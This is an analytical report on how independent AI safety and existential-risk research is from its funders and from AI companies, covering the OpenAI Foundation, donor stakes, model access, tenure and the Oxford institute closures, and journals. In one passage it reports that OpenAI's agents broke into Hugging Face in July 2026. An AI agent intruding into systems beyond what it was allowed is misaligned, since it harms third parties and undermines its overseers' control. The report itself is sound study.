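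Only a small part of the OpenAI Foundation's spending so far is clearly for AI safety research. In March 2026 its chair wrote that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in life sciences, jobs, community programmes and "AI resilience" (Taylor, *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, 2026). By December it had approved $1 billion in commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to a Chinese news report (凤凰网, *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构*, 2026). Its first life sciences grants came to $100 million. It also announced another $50 million for 163 local non-profits exploring uses of AI (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026).

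Safety research belongs to the resilience programme, which also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. Zaremba, who heads the programme, wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million of grants across the four areas. Manifund forecast that the Foundation would give nearly twice that, $250 million, to AI safety in 2026. The forecast could still be right, since Zaremba expected more grants to follow and Manifund may count some of the biosecurity and cybersecurity work. But if research on the safety of models received a quarter of the $130 million and no later grants, the effective number of funders for 2026 would fall from 3.0 to 2.5.

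Zaremba is a co-founder of OpenAI. According to the OpenAI Foundation's job advertisement *Program Officer, AI Model Safety*, staff investigate possible safety grants and recommend them to the Foundation's board. Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, joined that board in September 2026 and so is among the people who decide on the grants. Axios reported in *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) that he had also joined the company's board, but the OpenAI Foundation specifies that he is an observer there without a vote. He also sits on the Foundation's safety committee, which oversees safety across the company.

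His appointment gives expert judgement more weight, as Bourdieu would have wanted, but the conflict of interest remains. The programme plans to fund independent testing of AI models, so the board that approves the testers' funding also has ultimate control over a company whose models those testers may evaluate.

The Foundation's wealth creates a further conflict of interest. A 1% fall in OpenAI's value would cost it about $1.7 billion, nearly thirteen times the resilience grants that Zaremba described. A grantee who discovered a serious danger in an OpenAI model might cause such a fall. The Foundation could still welcome the discovery, because its stated mission is to make sure that advanced AI benefits everyone, it would rather learn of a danger early than after a disaster, and it could keep funding research after losing most of its assets. Once it has published several years of grants,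 outsiders could compare how often it renews the grants of OpenAI's critics and those of other evaluators.

### Donors whose wealth depends on AI companies

Some of the field's longtime donors have invested in AI companies. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz took part. Such investments could affect what a donor wants from research, but lists of grants do not include them.

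It is hard to predict in which direction a financial stake in an AI company might bias a funder. Shareholders in Anthropic gain when the company does well, and might therefore dislike research that supports a halt to AI development. They might also gain from strict safety rules if Anthropic could meet those rules more easily than its competitors. Or they may have invested to have some influence over a company they thought dangerous, and care little about the return. A donor who transfers shares to a charity gives up the personal profit, but the charity's budget will still rise and fall with the company's value.

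One way to measure this exposure is to multiply each funder's share of the field's money by the proportion of that funder's wealth that is in AI companies, and add up the results:

Exposure = s₁w₁ + s₂w₂ + … + sₙwₙ

Here s is the funder's share and w is the proportion of its wealth in AI companies. In the forecasts for 2026, the OpenAI Foundation provides 13.5% of the philanthropic money, and nearly all of its wealth is in OpenAI. If, for illustration, Coefficient Giving's donors had 10% of their wealth in AI companies, Tallinn had 50%, and the remaining funders had none, the exposure would be about 21%. If AI companies then lost half their value, the wealth behind the field's funding would shrink by about a tenth. A real calculation would need the donors' current holdings, which private investors seldom have to disclose.

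Exposure is likely to rise if Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public. Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving expects wealth from AI to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that this projection depends on both companies listing. Even 3% of that $40 billion would give AI safety $1.2 billion a year, roughly what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to it in 2026.

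The adviser who argued for more large funders thinks only three sources could match Good Ventures: Anthropic's co-founders, the OpenAI Foundation and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic. If each co-founder set up a separate foundation, the concentration index would fall, but all the foundations would have started with Anthropic shares, so a crash in the company's value would hit them together. Their founders would also have spent years working on the same approach to AI safety. Stan goes further and calls independent scrutiny of AI "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". That is too strong now, because most of Moskovitz's fortune comes from older technology companies, but it could become fair within a few years.

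Some new donors might use their wealth to fund criticism of the company that made them rich. Former employees know where its safety work is weakest, and once they have sold their shares, they have little to lose financially. A donor's history with a company is therefore not enough to show whether their money will bias research. Grantmakers could help by publishing their holdings in AI companies each year and excluding staff with large holdings from decisions about research on those companies.

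### Dependence on access

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research as one of two outside investigators. Redwood relies heavily on funding from Coefficient Giving, so it would appear independent of OpenAI to anyone who looked only at its accounts. But nobody outside OpenAI could have studied what happened inside its systems without its cooperation. Either Coefficient Giving, by withholding money, or OpenAI, by withholding access, could have prevented the work.

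OpenAI acknowledges the general problem. In announcing its gift to the Alignment Project, it described research that requires the most advanced models and large amounts of computing as "often difficult for independent researchers to explore". The Alignment Project offers some grantees computing resources, and so does Anthropic's fellowship for outside researchers, according to THE Journal's *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research* (2026). The OpenAI Foundation intends to make such support a regular part of its grants. Its safety staff will direct "AI resources" to grantees, and OpenAI Foundation's *Open roles* advertises a job managing a partnership with the company that covers "model access, tokens, and compute arrangements". (Tokens are the small units of text by which companies measure and charge for the use of a model.)

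Free credits can let a university group run thousands of experiments on an advanced model that it could never otherwise afford, and the group may find dangers that the company missed. But credits are also the kind of resource that Nienhüser had in mind, which can be critical whatever its share of a budget. That share also depends on whether the credits are counted and how they are valued. If a research centre receives $2 million in cash from philanthropists and credits with a list price of $500,000 from one AI company, the company's share of the centre's income is 20% if the credits are counted at list price and zero if they are left out.

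If the company withdrew, the centre's loss would depend on what its researchers need. Another donor could replace credits for ordinary use of a public model by buying the same access. Only the company can provide its unreleased models and its records of how it trained a model and what the model did during internal tests. A rival company may offer similar access to its own system, but that would not help researchers find out whether the first company's system is safe.

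Companies can also attach conditions to access. A company might ask to read a paper before publication so that it can remove trade secrets, or ask for a month's delay while it repairs a flaw that criminals could exploit. Both requests can be reasonable. A right to block the paper because of its conclusions would directly restrict intellectual independence. A long or open-ended review can have much the same effect, even if the company never formally refuses permission. To judge a paper's independence, readers therefore need to know which of these conditions its authors accepted, as well as who funded it.

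### Counting the papers that needed permission

A field's dependence on access could be measured by the share of its papers that nobody could have written without special permission from an AI company:

Permission share = papers that required special permission ÷ all AI safety papers

A reader would classify each paper by the least access its authors would have needed to answer its question. The following example divides 200 hypothetical papers this way.

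| Access the study required | Papers | Could a company have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| None, or models that anyone can download and run | 90 | No |
| Ordinary paid access to a company's model | 70 | Yes, by closing accounts or withdrawing the model |
| Free credits or computing that the authors could not afford | 25 | Yes, unless another donor paid |
| Unreleased models, internal records or other special permission | 15 | Yes |

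Under the strict definition, the permission share is 15 out of 200 papers, or 7.5%. It rises to 20% if papers that relied on free credits are included, and to 55% if those that relied on ordinary paid access are added as well, though a company that closed accounts to stop criticism would probably attract much attention. Publishing all three figures would be better than choosing one.

Authors could supply most of the information if journals and conferences asked them to declare model access alongside their funding. The declaration would name the company, describe the access, and state whether the company had a right to review, delay or block publication. Papers by company employees need a separate row because employees usually need their employer's approval to publish, whichever model they study.

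People would still disagree about the least access that a piece of research requires. One of the AI Safety Fund's projects, at the California Institute of Technology, aims to detect protein-based biological threats and might need nothing from chatbot developers. Apollo Research describes its monitors as "black box", meaning they watch what an agent does without examining its internal workings. Ordinary paid access might be enough to build them, but a company could argue that a convincing test requires its newest unreleased agent. Two people should therefore classify each paper separately and report how often they disagree.

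A high permission share would not prove that companies control the conclusions. Astronomers also need permission to use a large telescope, but committees of other astronomers usually allocate the time. An AI company could similarly let a public institute or outside panel decide which researchers may study its models, while keeping the right to refuse for narrow security reasons. The permission share would stay the same, but the company would have much less power over the research. The declarations should therefore also record who decided on access.

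Another weakness of the measure is that it includes only finished papers. If a company refused every request to study deception in its newest model, those studies would never appear, and the permission share would fall. A log of how many requests companies granted, refused or left unanswered for more than a few months would reveal this. Researchers could also report which projects they abandoned before asking, although their memories would be less reliable than a log.

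Researchers' choice of topic can have the same effect. The Alignment Project funds work in areas such as computational complexity, game theory and cryptography. Some of this work requires little more than a mathematician's time. OpenAI argues that outsiders are well placed to do it and that it would still matter if today's methods failed. Both points are plausible, but if outsiders moved into theory because they could not get access to the models, the permission share would fall while the companies kept research on their own systems to themselves.

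## Permanent posts and university support

A tenured professor can lose all her grants and keep her salary. There seems to be no published count of how many people in existential-risk studies or AI safety research have that protection. The best-documented centre is Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which hired people for two or three years at a time. According to Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), a final report by one of its longest-serving researchers, the institute closed in April 2024 with a large part of its biggest grant unspent.

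### What a permanent post protects

A researcher in a permanent post who publishes a conclusion that a donor dislikes risks only that donor's future funding. A researcher whose contract ends in 18 months has to think about who will pay for the next one.

But salaries are only part of the cost of research. Suppose one donor pays for a tenured computer scientist's three postdoctoral researchers, four doctoral students and large computing bill. If the donor leaves, the scientist keeps her job but may be working alone within a year or two. A philosopher in the same position would lose some colleagues but carry on writing. Tenure is therefore worth more in the parts of existential-risk studies that consist of reading and argument than in technical AI safety research, where an experiment can need a team and a lot of computing power.

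Universities also cut academic posts. Britské listy's *Jak Británie likviduje své univerzity* (2026), a Czech news report on a British Academy analysis, says that British universities lost nearly 4,000 posts in the social sciences, humanities and arts in the year to December 2024. English and classics each lost 8% of their staff. All but 110 of the lost posts were outside the Russell Group, the association of large research universities that includes Oxford and Cambridge, so posts at the most prestigious universities were much safer. That may change, because Russell Group universities have proposed more than 1,000 job cuts. The figures cover academic posts in general, and the risk to tenured staff was probably lower.

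### Defining the indicator

The indicator is a simple fraction:

Permanent-post share = permanent posts ÷ all researchers

Both numbers are in full-time equivalents, so two half-time researchers count as one. The denominator excludes doctoral students, who need a separate count. The hard part is deciding which posts are permanent, as the example of a hypothetical centre with 12.2 full-time-equivalent researchers shows.

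| Post | Full-time equivalent | Permanent? |
|---|---|---|
| Tenured professor working only on the field | 1 | Yes |
| Tenured professor giving the field one day a week | 0.2 | Yes, for the 0.2 |
| Professor in a chair that a donor endowed | 1 | Yes, if the university owns the endowment |
| Researchers on open-ended contracts that end with a grant | 4 | No |
| Researchers on fixed-term contracts | 6 | No |

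By these rules the share is 2.2 ÷ 12.2, or 18%. Excluding endowed chairs would lower it to 10%, and counting every contract described as "open-ended" as permanent would raise it to 51%. Contracts that end with a grant therefore affect the result far more than the other doubtful cases, but they can't be identified from a staff list. An auditor would have to ask the university what happens to each person when the funding ends.

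In the table, the professor who spends one day a week on existential risk counts as 0.2. This understates her freedom to speak, because her whole salary is safe whatever she says about the subject. But the field cannot rely on her, since she can move to another subject that interests her more without losing any pay.

Some people have a permanent post in one place and work in another. In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, Vivalt explained that she was taking leave from the University of Toronto to run the Oxford institute, which studied how to do the most good. If her Toronto post was permanent, she had a job to return to when the institute closed. A count of the whole field should include her post once, under Toronto, while a count of the institute's own posts should list her directorship as temporary, because the institute did not provide her job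 security.

An open-ended job at an AI company meets the literal definition because the company pays for it from its own revenue. But the company can close a team or dismiss its members when its plans change, so company jobs need their own row, as do government jobs.

### How many researchers have one

The September 2025 count of roughly 1,100 AI safety staff can serve as the denominator. About 860 of them work at non-profits, universities and smaller companies, and the rest at large AI developers and government bodies. The count records employers but not contract types, so the numerator has to be a guess. The following calculation assumes, for illustration, that universities have 50 full-time-equivalent permanent posts, and it treats every job at a government body or large AI developer as secure.

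| Jobs counted as permanent | Number | Share of 1,100 |
|---|---|---|
| University posts only (assumed) | 50 | 5% |
| With government jobs | 180 | 16% |
| With large-company jobs too | 290 | 26% |

Even under the most generous rule, about three-quarters of the field would have no permanent post. Raising the university share alone to 10% would require 110 permanent posts, which is a lot when even a well-known university group such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI has fewer than 20 technical staff, most of whom are unlikely to be professors. By early 2025, more than 200 researchers had listed "AI safety" on their Google Scholar profiles. An auditor could reasonably start with that list, although many of the people on it work at companies or non-profits.

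No comparable headcount exists for existential-risk studies, but the field is small. Jehn and colleagues found that a small group of authors writes many of its articles and that most of the research takes place in the United States and Britain. A few permanent posts could therefore secure a large part of the field's output, which could suffer badly if a few researchers left.

Information that three organisations have published about themselves suggests that short contracts are common, though none of it is an audit. All three began at Oxford. One of them, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), was once a programme of the Future of Humanity Institute and is now an independent non-profit. GovAI's figures come from its *Annual Report 2025*, and the figure for the Global Priorities Institute comes from *Update on GPI's activities and plans for 2022*.

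| Organisation | People | Length of contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute, just before the pandemic | About 40 staff | Two or three years |
| Global Priorities Institute, late 2021 | 15 full-time researchers | Included postdocs, who are normally temporary |
| GovAI, 2025 | 74 fellows, besides its own staff | Three months for fellows, a year for visitors |

Job titles are a poor guide to whether a post is permanent. *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a journalist's account by Ough based on interviews with former staff, reports that people who worked at the institute had to accept temporary contracts. Yet Anders Sandberg, who joined in January 2006, became a senior research fellow, a title that sounds permanent.

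The share of researchers in permanent posts can also fall without anyone's position getting worse. In its early years, the institute had three salaried researchers besides its director, Nick Bostrom. If his post counted as permanent, the share was 25%. If 30 of the 40 staff at the institute's peak were researchers, the share had fallen to about 3%, only because donors had paid for more temporary jobs. Anyone publishing the share should therefore also give the number of permanent posts.

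### The Future of Humanity Institute

The institute opened in 2005 as a three-year project, with money that the technology entrepreneur James Martin had given to Oxford. It was short of money in its first years, so staff took on less relevant work, including a European project on human enhancement. In those years, academics from outside the institute sat on its appointment panels and favoured candidates whose work they could recognise. One member complained at the time that a lack of unrestricted money forced the institute to "chase academic funding pots".

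Open Philanthropy's grant of £13.3 million in 2018 changed this. It was then the largest donation in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, to which the institute belonged, and according to Sandberg it left the staff free to expand in whatever directions they thought most useful. So a single dominant donor gave these researchers more choice of subject than a mix of smaller funders had. This suggests that concentrated funding is not a simple measure of lost freedom, but Open Philanthropy shared the institute's goals, so the case doesn't show what would have happened if the two had disagreed.

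The money came from the donor, but the institute needed the faculty's approval to hire anyone. Starting in 2020, the faculty froze both hiring and fundraising. It occasionally relaxed the hiring freeze after negotiation, but by June 2022 the institute had shrunk to its 2017 size. The restrictions also kept a project to forecast the spread of COVID-19 from expanding. A philanthropist offered to pay for the expansion, which would have required hiring outside software engineers, but getting the university to accept the grant proved too difficult. Staff invented a unit of bureaucracy called "the Oxford", equal to the 308 emails it had taken to get one small grant into the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it.

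The institute asked Open Philanthropy to press the university's vice-chancellor for more autonomy. Staff told Ough that the request was poorly received. The institute also discussed moving to the Faculty of Physics, joining one of the colleges, and leaving Oxford, but staff valued their connection with the university and none of the plans succeeded. Only the AI governance programme, by then the institute's largest team, left to escape the faculty's restrictions. It did so in 2021 and became GovAI.

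According to the Future of Humanity Institute's closing statement, the faculty decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg explains that the institute had chosen short contracts because dismissing anyone at Oxford was practically impossible, and it wanted to take chances on unusual people. Only about 30% of those it hired were offered an extension. The short contracts later made it easy for the faculty to close the institute, because it could let them run out without dismissing anybody. If ten of the institute's researchers had held tenured posts, Oxford could still have abolished its name and budget, but would have had to keep paying those researchers to study what they liked.

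The reasons the faculty turned against the institute are still disputed, and most of the detailed evidence comes from one side. The Oxford Times reported that Bostrom spoke of "a pressure to conform" and "death by bureaucracy". The university told the paper that it regularly considers the best structures for its research and had decided on closure "after such consideration", which does not explain the decision. *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, an article in the student newspaper Cherwell, quotes a university statement that called the decision "difficult" and thanked the researchers, also without explaining it. According to Bostrom, the university told him privately that it lacked the operational capacity to manage the institute.

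One possible cause of the closure is a racist email that Bostrom wrote in 1996 and that became public in January 2023. The university suspended and investigated him, then accepted as sincere the apology he had made in January and let him return in August. Bostrom says he asked whether the email had contributed to the closure and the university told him it had not. The freeze began more than two years before the email became public, which gives this some support, but the scandal may still have weakened an institute already in trouble.

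Former staff also blame the institute itself. Sandberg admits that it neglected university politics and made serious mistakes in dealing with other parts of Oxford. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Some offences were trivial, such as travelling without risk assessments or failing to cancel a visitor's SIM card. More fundamentally, the faculty valued papers in prestigious philosophy journals, while the institute cared more about ideas that could improve the world, and most of its researchers were not philosophers. Wilhelm Wundt was also an outsider in philosophy, but he held a secure chair, whereas the institute's staff had only temporary contracts in a faculty that did not much want their subject.

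### The Global Priorities Institute

For a while, the Global Priorities Institute's survival was a good reason to put most of the blame on the Future of Humanity Institute's own conduct. The two institutes belonged to the same faculty, shared a building and had a funder in common. In November 2024, Ough described the Global Priorities Institute as less zany and "more academically legible". It published steadily in philosophy journals that the faculty respected, and it organised conventional lectures and workshops.

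The Global Priorities Institute also closed, at the end of July 2025. Its *History of GPI* gives the date but no reason, and neither the university nor any donor seems to have explained the decision publicly. The closure weakens the argument that a centre could survive at Oxford just by behaving like a normal academic department, but it does not show that the faculty forced this institute out as well.

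Lack of money is one possible cause. According to Open Philanthropy's *Global Priorities Institute*, the donor granted the institute £2.4 million over five years from February 2018, or about £480,000 a year. It supported the institute again in February 2023 and later added two grants worth another £2.4 million for running costs. The donor was clearly still interested then, but it might have declined the next application. The faculty might also have refused to extend the arrangement, or the staff might have decided they could do better work elsewhere.

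Two facts would help to separate these explanations: how much money the institute had left when it closed, and whether it had been free to hire during its last year. A centre has probably lost its donor if it closes with no money and open vacancies, but it has lost its host's support if it closes with money left and a ban on hiring.

### Why a centre needs its host

A university gives a centre things that are hard to buy, including its name, doctoral students, libraries, and colleagues in other subjects. In return, it becomes the legal employer of the centre's staff and often the only body that can accept a grant or sign a contract. In Emerson's terms, the centre then depends on its host as well as its donor. The host may be harder to replace, because the centre would have to move its staff, students and grants all at once, whereas it could apply to another donor the month after losing one.

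A second donor does not reduce the risk that a centre loses its host university. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that a centre's only donor withdraws and, independently, a 10% chance that its host does. The chance that the centre keeps both its funding and its host through the year is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. Adding a second donor who could cover the whole budget alone, and who is independently just as likely to leave, raises this to 0.99 × 0.9, or 89%. No number of further donors can raise it above 90%, because the risk from the host remains, and the dependence ratio does not measure that risk.

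The two risks are rarely independent. A hiring freeze leaves grants unspent, which makes a donor less likely to give again, and a donor who lobbies on a centre's behalf may annoy the host, as Open Philanthropy apparently did. Donors could reduce the damage by requiring in the grant terms that unspent money follow the research team if it moves. They could also pay a university to create a few permanent posts before expanding a centre with temporary ones, although the university would have to agree to keep the permanent posts when the money ended.

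Some teams can leave their university. GovAI left Oxford and its rules, and has since grown enough to run fellowships in both London and Washington. But outside a university it cannot offer tenured posts, and its fellowships last only three months. It no longer depends on a faculty, but it is more exposed to donors. This may well have been a good exchange for research on fast-moving policy. It would be less suitable for a scholar who wanted to spend ten years on a theory that no funder yet understands.

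Both Oxford closures happened in one faculty, so they may reflect that faculty's practices more than those of universities in general. A better test would be to track every university centre in existential risk and AI safety for ten years and record which ones closed, who employed their staff, and whether donors were still willing to fund them.

### Is tenure a fair yardstick?

A sceptic could say that the permanent-post share measures how old and conventional a field is, and has little to do with its independence. Universities take decades to create chairs in a new subject. The best-paid jobs in AI safety are in companies, where a 2023 estimate put typical salaries at about $200,000 at Google DeepMind, $290,000 at OpenAI and $360,000 at Anthropic. Someone who chooses one of those jobs over a professorship lowers the field's share without being disadvantaged, and may also get better access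 to advanced models.

The youth of existential-risk studies now explains a shortage of permanent posts less well than it once did. The field has had a research institute at Oxford or Cambridge since 2005, long enough for several generations of junior academics to have come up for permanent jobs. AI safety research can more reasonably be called young, because most of its growth is recent.

Comparing AI safety research with machine learning as a whole would test the point about pay, because the same companies recruit from the same universities in both. A fair comparison would exclude company staff from both totals. If 20% of the remaining machine learning researchers had permanent posts and only 5% of those in AI safety did, high company salaries could not explain much of the gap, since companies recruit from both groups. If the two shares were similar, the problem would be general to machine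 learning rather than specific to AI safety. The test needs data on contracts, which AI safety researchers have not collected.

Bostrom has a more basic objection to permanent posts. He described the faculty's attitude as hiring someone to teach ancient philosophy and, when that person retires 40 years later, hiring someone else to teach it. He wanted to change subjects as the world changed, and his institute moved from human enhancement to AI in about five years. If the field consisted entirely of professors appointed in 2008, they might still be writing about cognitive drugs. Permanent staff can also be timid or unproductive, and nobody can easily replace them.

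But Sandberg concludes from the same experience that long-term funding with few restrictions on topic is worth more than a large sum. This suggests measuring how long researchers' salaries are guaranteed, as well as whether they have tenure. If a centre's three-year contracts start at evenly spread dates, its researchers have an average of 18 months of guaranteed salary left at any time. Three-month fellows average six weeks, and a professor twenty years from retirement has 240 months.

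The median number of guaranteed months would reflect the security a donor provides by offering ten-year fellowships, which add nothing to the permanent-post share. It would also accurately represent company jobs, which pay well but are often secure only for the notice period. It is easier to falsify than a count of tenured posts, because an employer can promise ten years and insert a clause that ends the contract if funding stops, so an auditor would still have to read the contracts.

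## Journals, conferences and learned societies

To be hired by most university departments, researchers on fixed-term contracts need papers in journals those departments respect. Existential-risk studies has no journal that covers the whole field. AI safety research gained an international society in 2024 and a journal in 2026. Donors already active in the field support both.

### Why the certifier matters

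Grant officers mostly judge plans, while journal referees judge finished work, so the referees' approval is informative even to people who have never heard of the researcher's donor. A hiring committee that knows nothing about a researcher's subject can treat her paper in a good journal as evidence of quality, whereas a large grant from a foundation with strong views is mainly evidence that the foundation likes her work.

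Journals can also impose rules that individual researchers cannot impose on their colleagues. An editor can refuse papers whose authors do not declare who funded the work, or which AI company gave them access to a model and on what terms. The officers of a learned society, a membership association of researchers, can write a code on conflicts of interest for a whole field, award prizes, and defend a member whom a donor or company attacks. If a field has no such officers, journalists and ministers who want to know what its researchers think may ask its largest funder instead.

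An outsider can judge a journal or society's independence by asking who pays for it, who appoints its editors, whether its referees come from outside the donor network, and whether members elect its board. The dependence ratio measures the funding, but appointments need a separate check because a donor can pay every bill without having any say over the editors. An editor chosen for a fixed term by a university press or the members can publish a paper the donor hates without losing the job.

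Checking whether referees are independent requires a rule for who belongs to the donor network. A workable rule would include anyone who in the past three years has received a salary or grant from a main funder, or has evaluated applications for one. The journal could then publish the share of its papers that had at least one referee from outside the network. In a small field, choosing referees at random would not guarantee an outside referee. Suppose 30 people work on a topic and 20 of them depend on the same donor. If an editor picks two referees at random for a paper by one of the 20, there is a 42% chance (19/29 × 18/28) that both also depend on that donor. The journal could require one outside referee per paper, but the same ten people would then have to do a great deal of refereeing.

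Learned societies in small fields can elect their boards. The International Society for Artificial Life (ISAL) recently announced the seven winners of its board election, four of them newcomers. The much larger Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) has bylaws that cover members' voting rights and dues. An election is better evidence of independence if there are more candidates than seats and the sitting board cannot veto nominations.

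### Mapping the existential-risk literature

The best evidence on where existential-risk researchers publish comes from Jehn and colleagues, who searched the OpenAlex catalogue in July 2024. They found 3,437 documents and grouped them by bibliographic coupling, which treats two documents as similar if they cite the same works. A shared reference counts for less when more documents cite it. A reference cited by 300 documents in the collection adds 1/300 to the link between any two of them, while one cited by four documents adds 1/4.

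Software then sorted the connected documents into clusters. The researchers dropped the clusters that most of the team judged irrelevant, such as papers that use "existential risk" in connection with a patient's illness. The remaining 1,105 documents formed ten clusters. Eight cover one topic each: AI, climate change, pandemics, new biotechnologies, food security after a catastrophe, transhumanism (the idea of using technology to enhance human beings), governance, and risk management. The other two contain the field's foundational texts and work on reasoning about risk.

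Output has grown to more than 150 documents a year, though it dipped in 2020, perhaps because researchers turned to COVID-19. About a quarter of each year's publications are about AI.

A small group of authors wrote most of the documents in the foundations cluster, and even more so in the food security cluster, but not in the others. Seth Baum and David Denkenberger have published the most. Many of the most prolific authors work at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute or the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, or worked at the Future of Humanity Institute until it closed. A funding problem at one institute can therefore affect a whole topic. Around the time the review appeared, ALLFED was asking the public for $800,000 to avoid cutting its programmes.

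Authors in the United States and Britain contribute about 60% of the publications, and about 75% of authors are men. None of the ten most prolific authors is a woman. The gender figures are approximate because they rely on software that guesses gender from first names. Science as a whole also has more male authors, and the field's best-known institutes happen to be in two countries, so these imbalances do not show donor influence. But they reduce the number of people an editor is likely to think of as referees, and Jehn and colleagues add that the concentration of institutes makes it hard for researchers elsewhere to enter the field.

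No journal publishes across all ten clusters. *Futures* is prominent in the overall totals but matters only in the foundations cluster, and *AI & Society* matters only in the clusters on artificial intelligence and on reasoning and risk. An author who writes about food supplies after a nuclear war may never deal with the same editor as one who writes about deceptive AI. Jehn and colleagues note that the field's conferences, such as those at Stanford and Cambridge, take place almost exclusively in Britain and the United States.

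### Should the field start a journal?

Jehn and colleagues recommend more conferences and possibly a new journal that would be free for authors and readers. They are unsure about the journal because the field may be too small for one, and an interdisciplinary field might gain more by publishing in other subjects' journals. They suggest a curated collection on a preprint server as an alternative, along with services such as The Unjournal that arrange evaluations of papers outside journals.

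A journal seems possible, but it would be thin. If it attracted one in five of the 150 documents that appear each year, it would publish about 30 papers a year, enough for four issues of seven or eight. If those papers were spread evenly over the ten clusters, each topic would get three a year, so an expert on pandemics would have little reason to read the journal regularly.

A free journal has no income from subscriptions or author fees, so somebody else must pay for it. In this field that would probably be one of the usual donors, and a journal meant to give researchers independence would then have a dependence ratio close to 100%. University libraries could share the cost instead. If the journal cost $100,000 a year, fifty libraries could each pay $2,000, and losing one of them would do little harm. Persuading fifty librarians to support a new journal in a small field would take longer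 than persuading one foundation, which is probably why founders of journals go to foundations.

### What the review leaves out

The search found only documents that use the terms "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk". Most research on nuclear war uses neither term, although it concerns one of the clearest threats to civilisation and is older than both. If the search had included work by nuclear specialists and by climate scientists who study extreme warming, authorship would probably look less concentrated, and the field would have more journals to choose from.

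About half of the original documents shared too few references with the rest to join a cluster, sometimes because OpenAlex had incomplete reference lists. Cremer and Kemp's critique of the field was one of them. Jehn and colleagues went through the unconnected documents by hand and discuss the critique, but their statistics don't include it. Using the clusters alone would therefore underestimate how much criticism the field produces.

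The review's biggest gap for measuring independence is its lack of data on who funded the documents. Somebody could fill this gap fairly easily, because the researchers published their data and code. Reading the funding statements of all 1,105 documents at ten minutes each would take about 184 hours, or five weeks of full-time work. Many philosophy papers have no funding statement, so the result would be a minimum for the number of funded documents.

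The reviewers all have experience in the field they reviewed. Open Philanthropy, the field's largest donor, paid for the work, and the field's two most prolific authors commented on drafts. But one of the reviewers, Kemp, is among the field's best-known critics, and the review appeared in *Earth System Dynamics*, a journal outside the field, after two anonymous referees had read it. The review would probably count as independent on the journals indicator, despite its funding, because an outside journal decided to publish it.

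### Where AI safety researchers publish

Much technical AI safety research never reaches a journal. A 2022 study by Kirchner and colleagues, cited by Jehn and colleagues, gathered AI safety research from many sources and found only a small fraction of it in traditional academic outlets. The usual outlets differ mainly in who checks the work and when.

| Outlet | Who lets the work appear | Checks before it appears | Checks afterwards |
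|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong | Anyone with an account can post, subject to moderators | No referees | Public votes and comments |
| Alignment Forum | Members whom the forum has approved | No referees | Public votes and comments |
| Company blog | The company | Colleagues and managers | Whatever outsiders choose to write |
| arXiv, a preprint server | Moderators, who check that it is a suitable research paper | No referees | None that the server organises |
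| Workshop at a conference | The workshop's organisers | Usually brief refereeing | Discussion at the event |
| Main machine-learning conference | The programme chairs | Several referees, usually without the authors' names | Replies in later papers |

Company blogs are the least independent because the employer controls what appears, although outsiders can sometimes test the claims. Researchers often post a paper on arXiv, summarise it on a forum and submit the same paper to a conference, whose referees may be the first people required to read it closely.

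A researcher can post a result on a forum in the evening and receive a correction from an expert the next morning, while a journal might take so long to publish a paper that the AI model in it is obsolete. LessWrong is open to people with no degree or employer in the field. Objections appear publicly beneath the post, so readers can judge both sides, whereas journals often keep referee reports private. Forums also accept failed experiments and half-finished ideas that few journals would publish.

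But most posts do not get this kind of attention. *An alignment journal features and policies*, a post by the organisers of the new journal, argues that feedback on forums is very uneven and that all but the most popular work often lacks deep expert review. It adds that universities give experts little credit for such reviewing. The organisers had a reason to stress the weaknesses of forums, which compete with their journal, but Jehn and colleagues, writing from outside AI safety, make a related complaint that scholarly search engines do not find forum posts, so the work is "essentially lost" to people outside the community.

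Reputation on a forum is also hard to separate from reputation among donors. The two leaders of MIRI, whose founder's writings inspired LessWrong, were among the Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators in 2025. A newcomer who attacks MIRI's view of AI on LessWrong may be criticising people who will later help decide whether she gets a grant. LessWrong also gives more weight to votes from users with a long record of popular posts, so established members have the most influence over which posts others see.

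Defenders of forums can reply that experts in any small specialty judge one another, and that Bourdieu thought an autonomous science should work this way. People in the AI safety community also argued openly over their main funder's grant to OpenAI. LessWrong lets readers vote separately on whether a comment is useful and whether they agree with it, which may help unpopular arguments. But a journal editor can choose a referee from outside the community, whereas forum readers decide for themselves whether to take part.

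To test how well forum votes work as a form of review, researchers could remove the names and scores from 100 technical posts and pay experts with no connection to the forum or its donors to rate them. If the experts' ratings mostly matched the votes, voting would be a cheap and reasonable form of review. If posts that challenged common views in the community got fewer votes than other posts the experts rated equally highly, the votes would partly measure agreement.

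### The Alignment Journal

The Alignment Journal is an attempt to add formal peer review to this system. It publishes work on the scientific foundations of making AI systems do what people intend. It began by inviting authors to submit papers and plans to open submissions to everyone in October 2026.

All the money the journal has disclosed comes from within the donor network. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, paid for the first year, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund added more. NTT Research, the research arm of a Japanese telecommunications company, provided in-kind support. The journal currently belongs to Principles of Intelligence, a non-profit that runs a research fellowship, but expects to become a separate organisation.

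Whether the journal's papers would count as independent depends on who the main funders are. Coefficient Giving supplied 72% of the field's philanthropic money in 2025. If it is the only main funder, the papers count as independent, provided that none of its money reaches the journal through the two funds. If the Survival and Flourishing Fund is also a main funder, none of the papers count.

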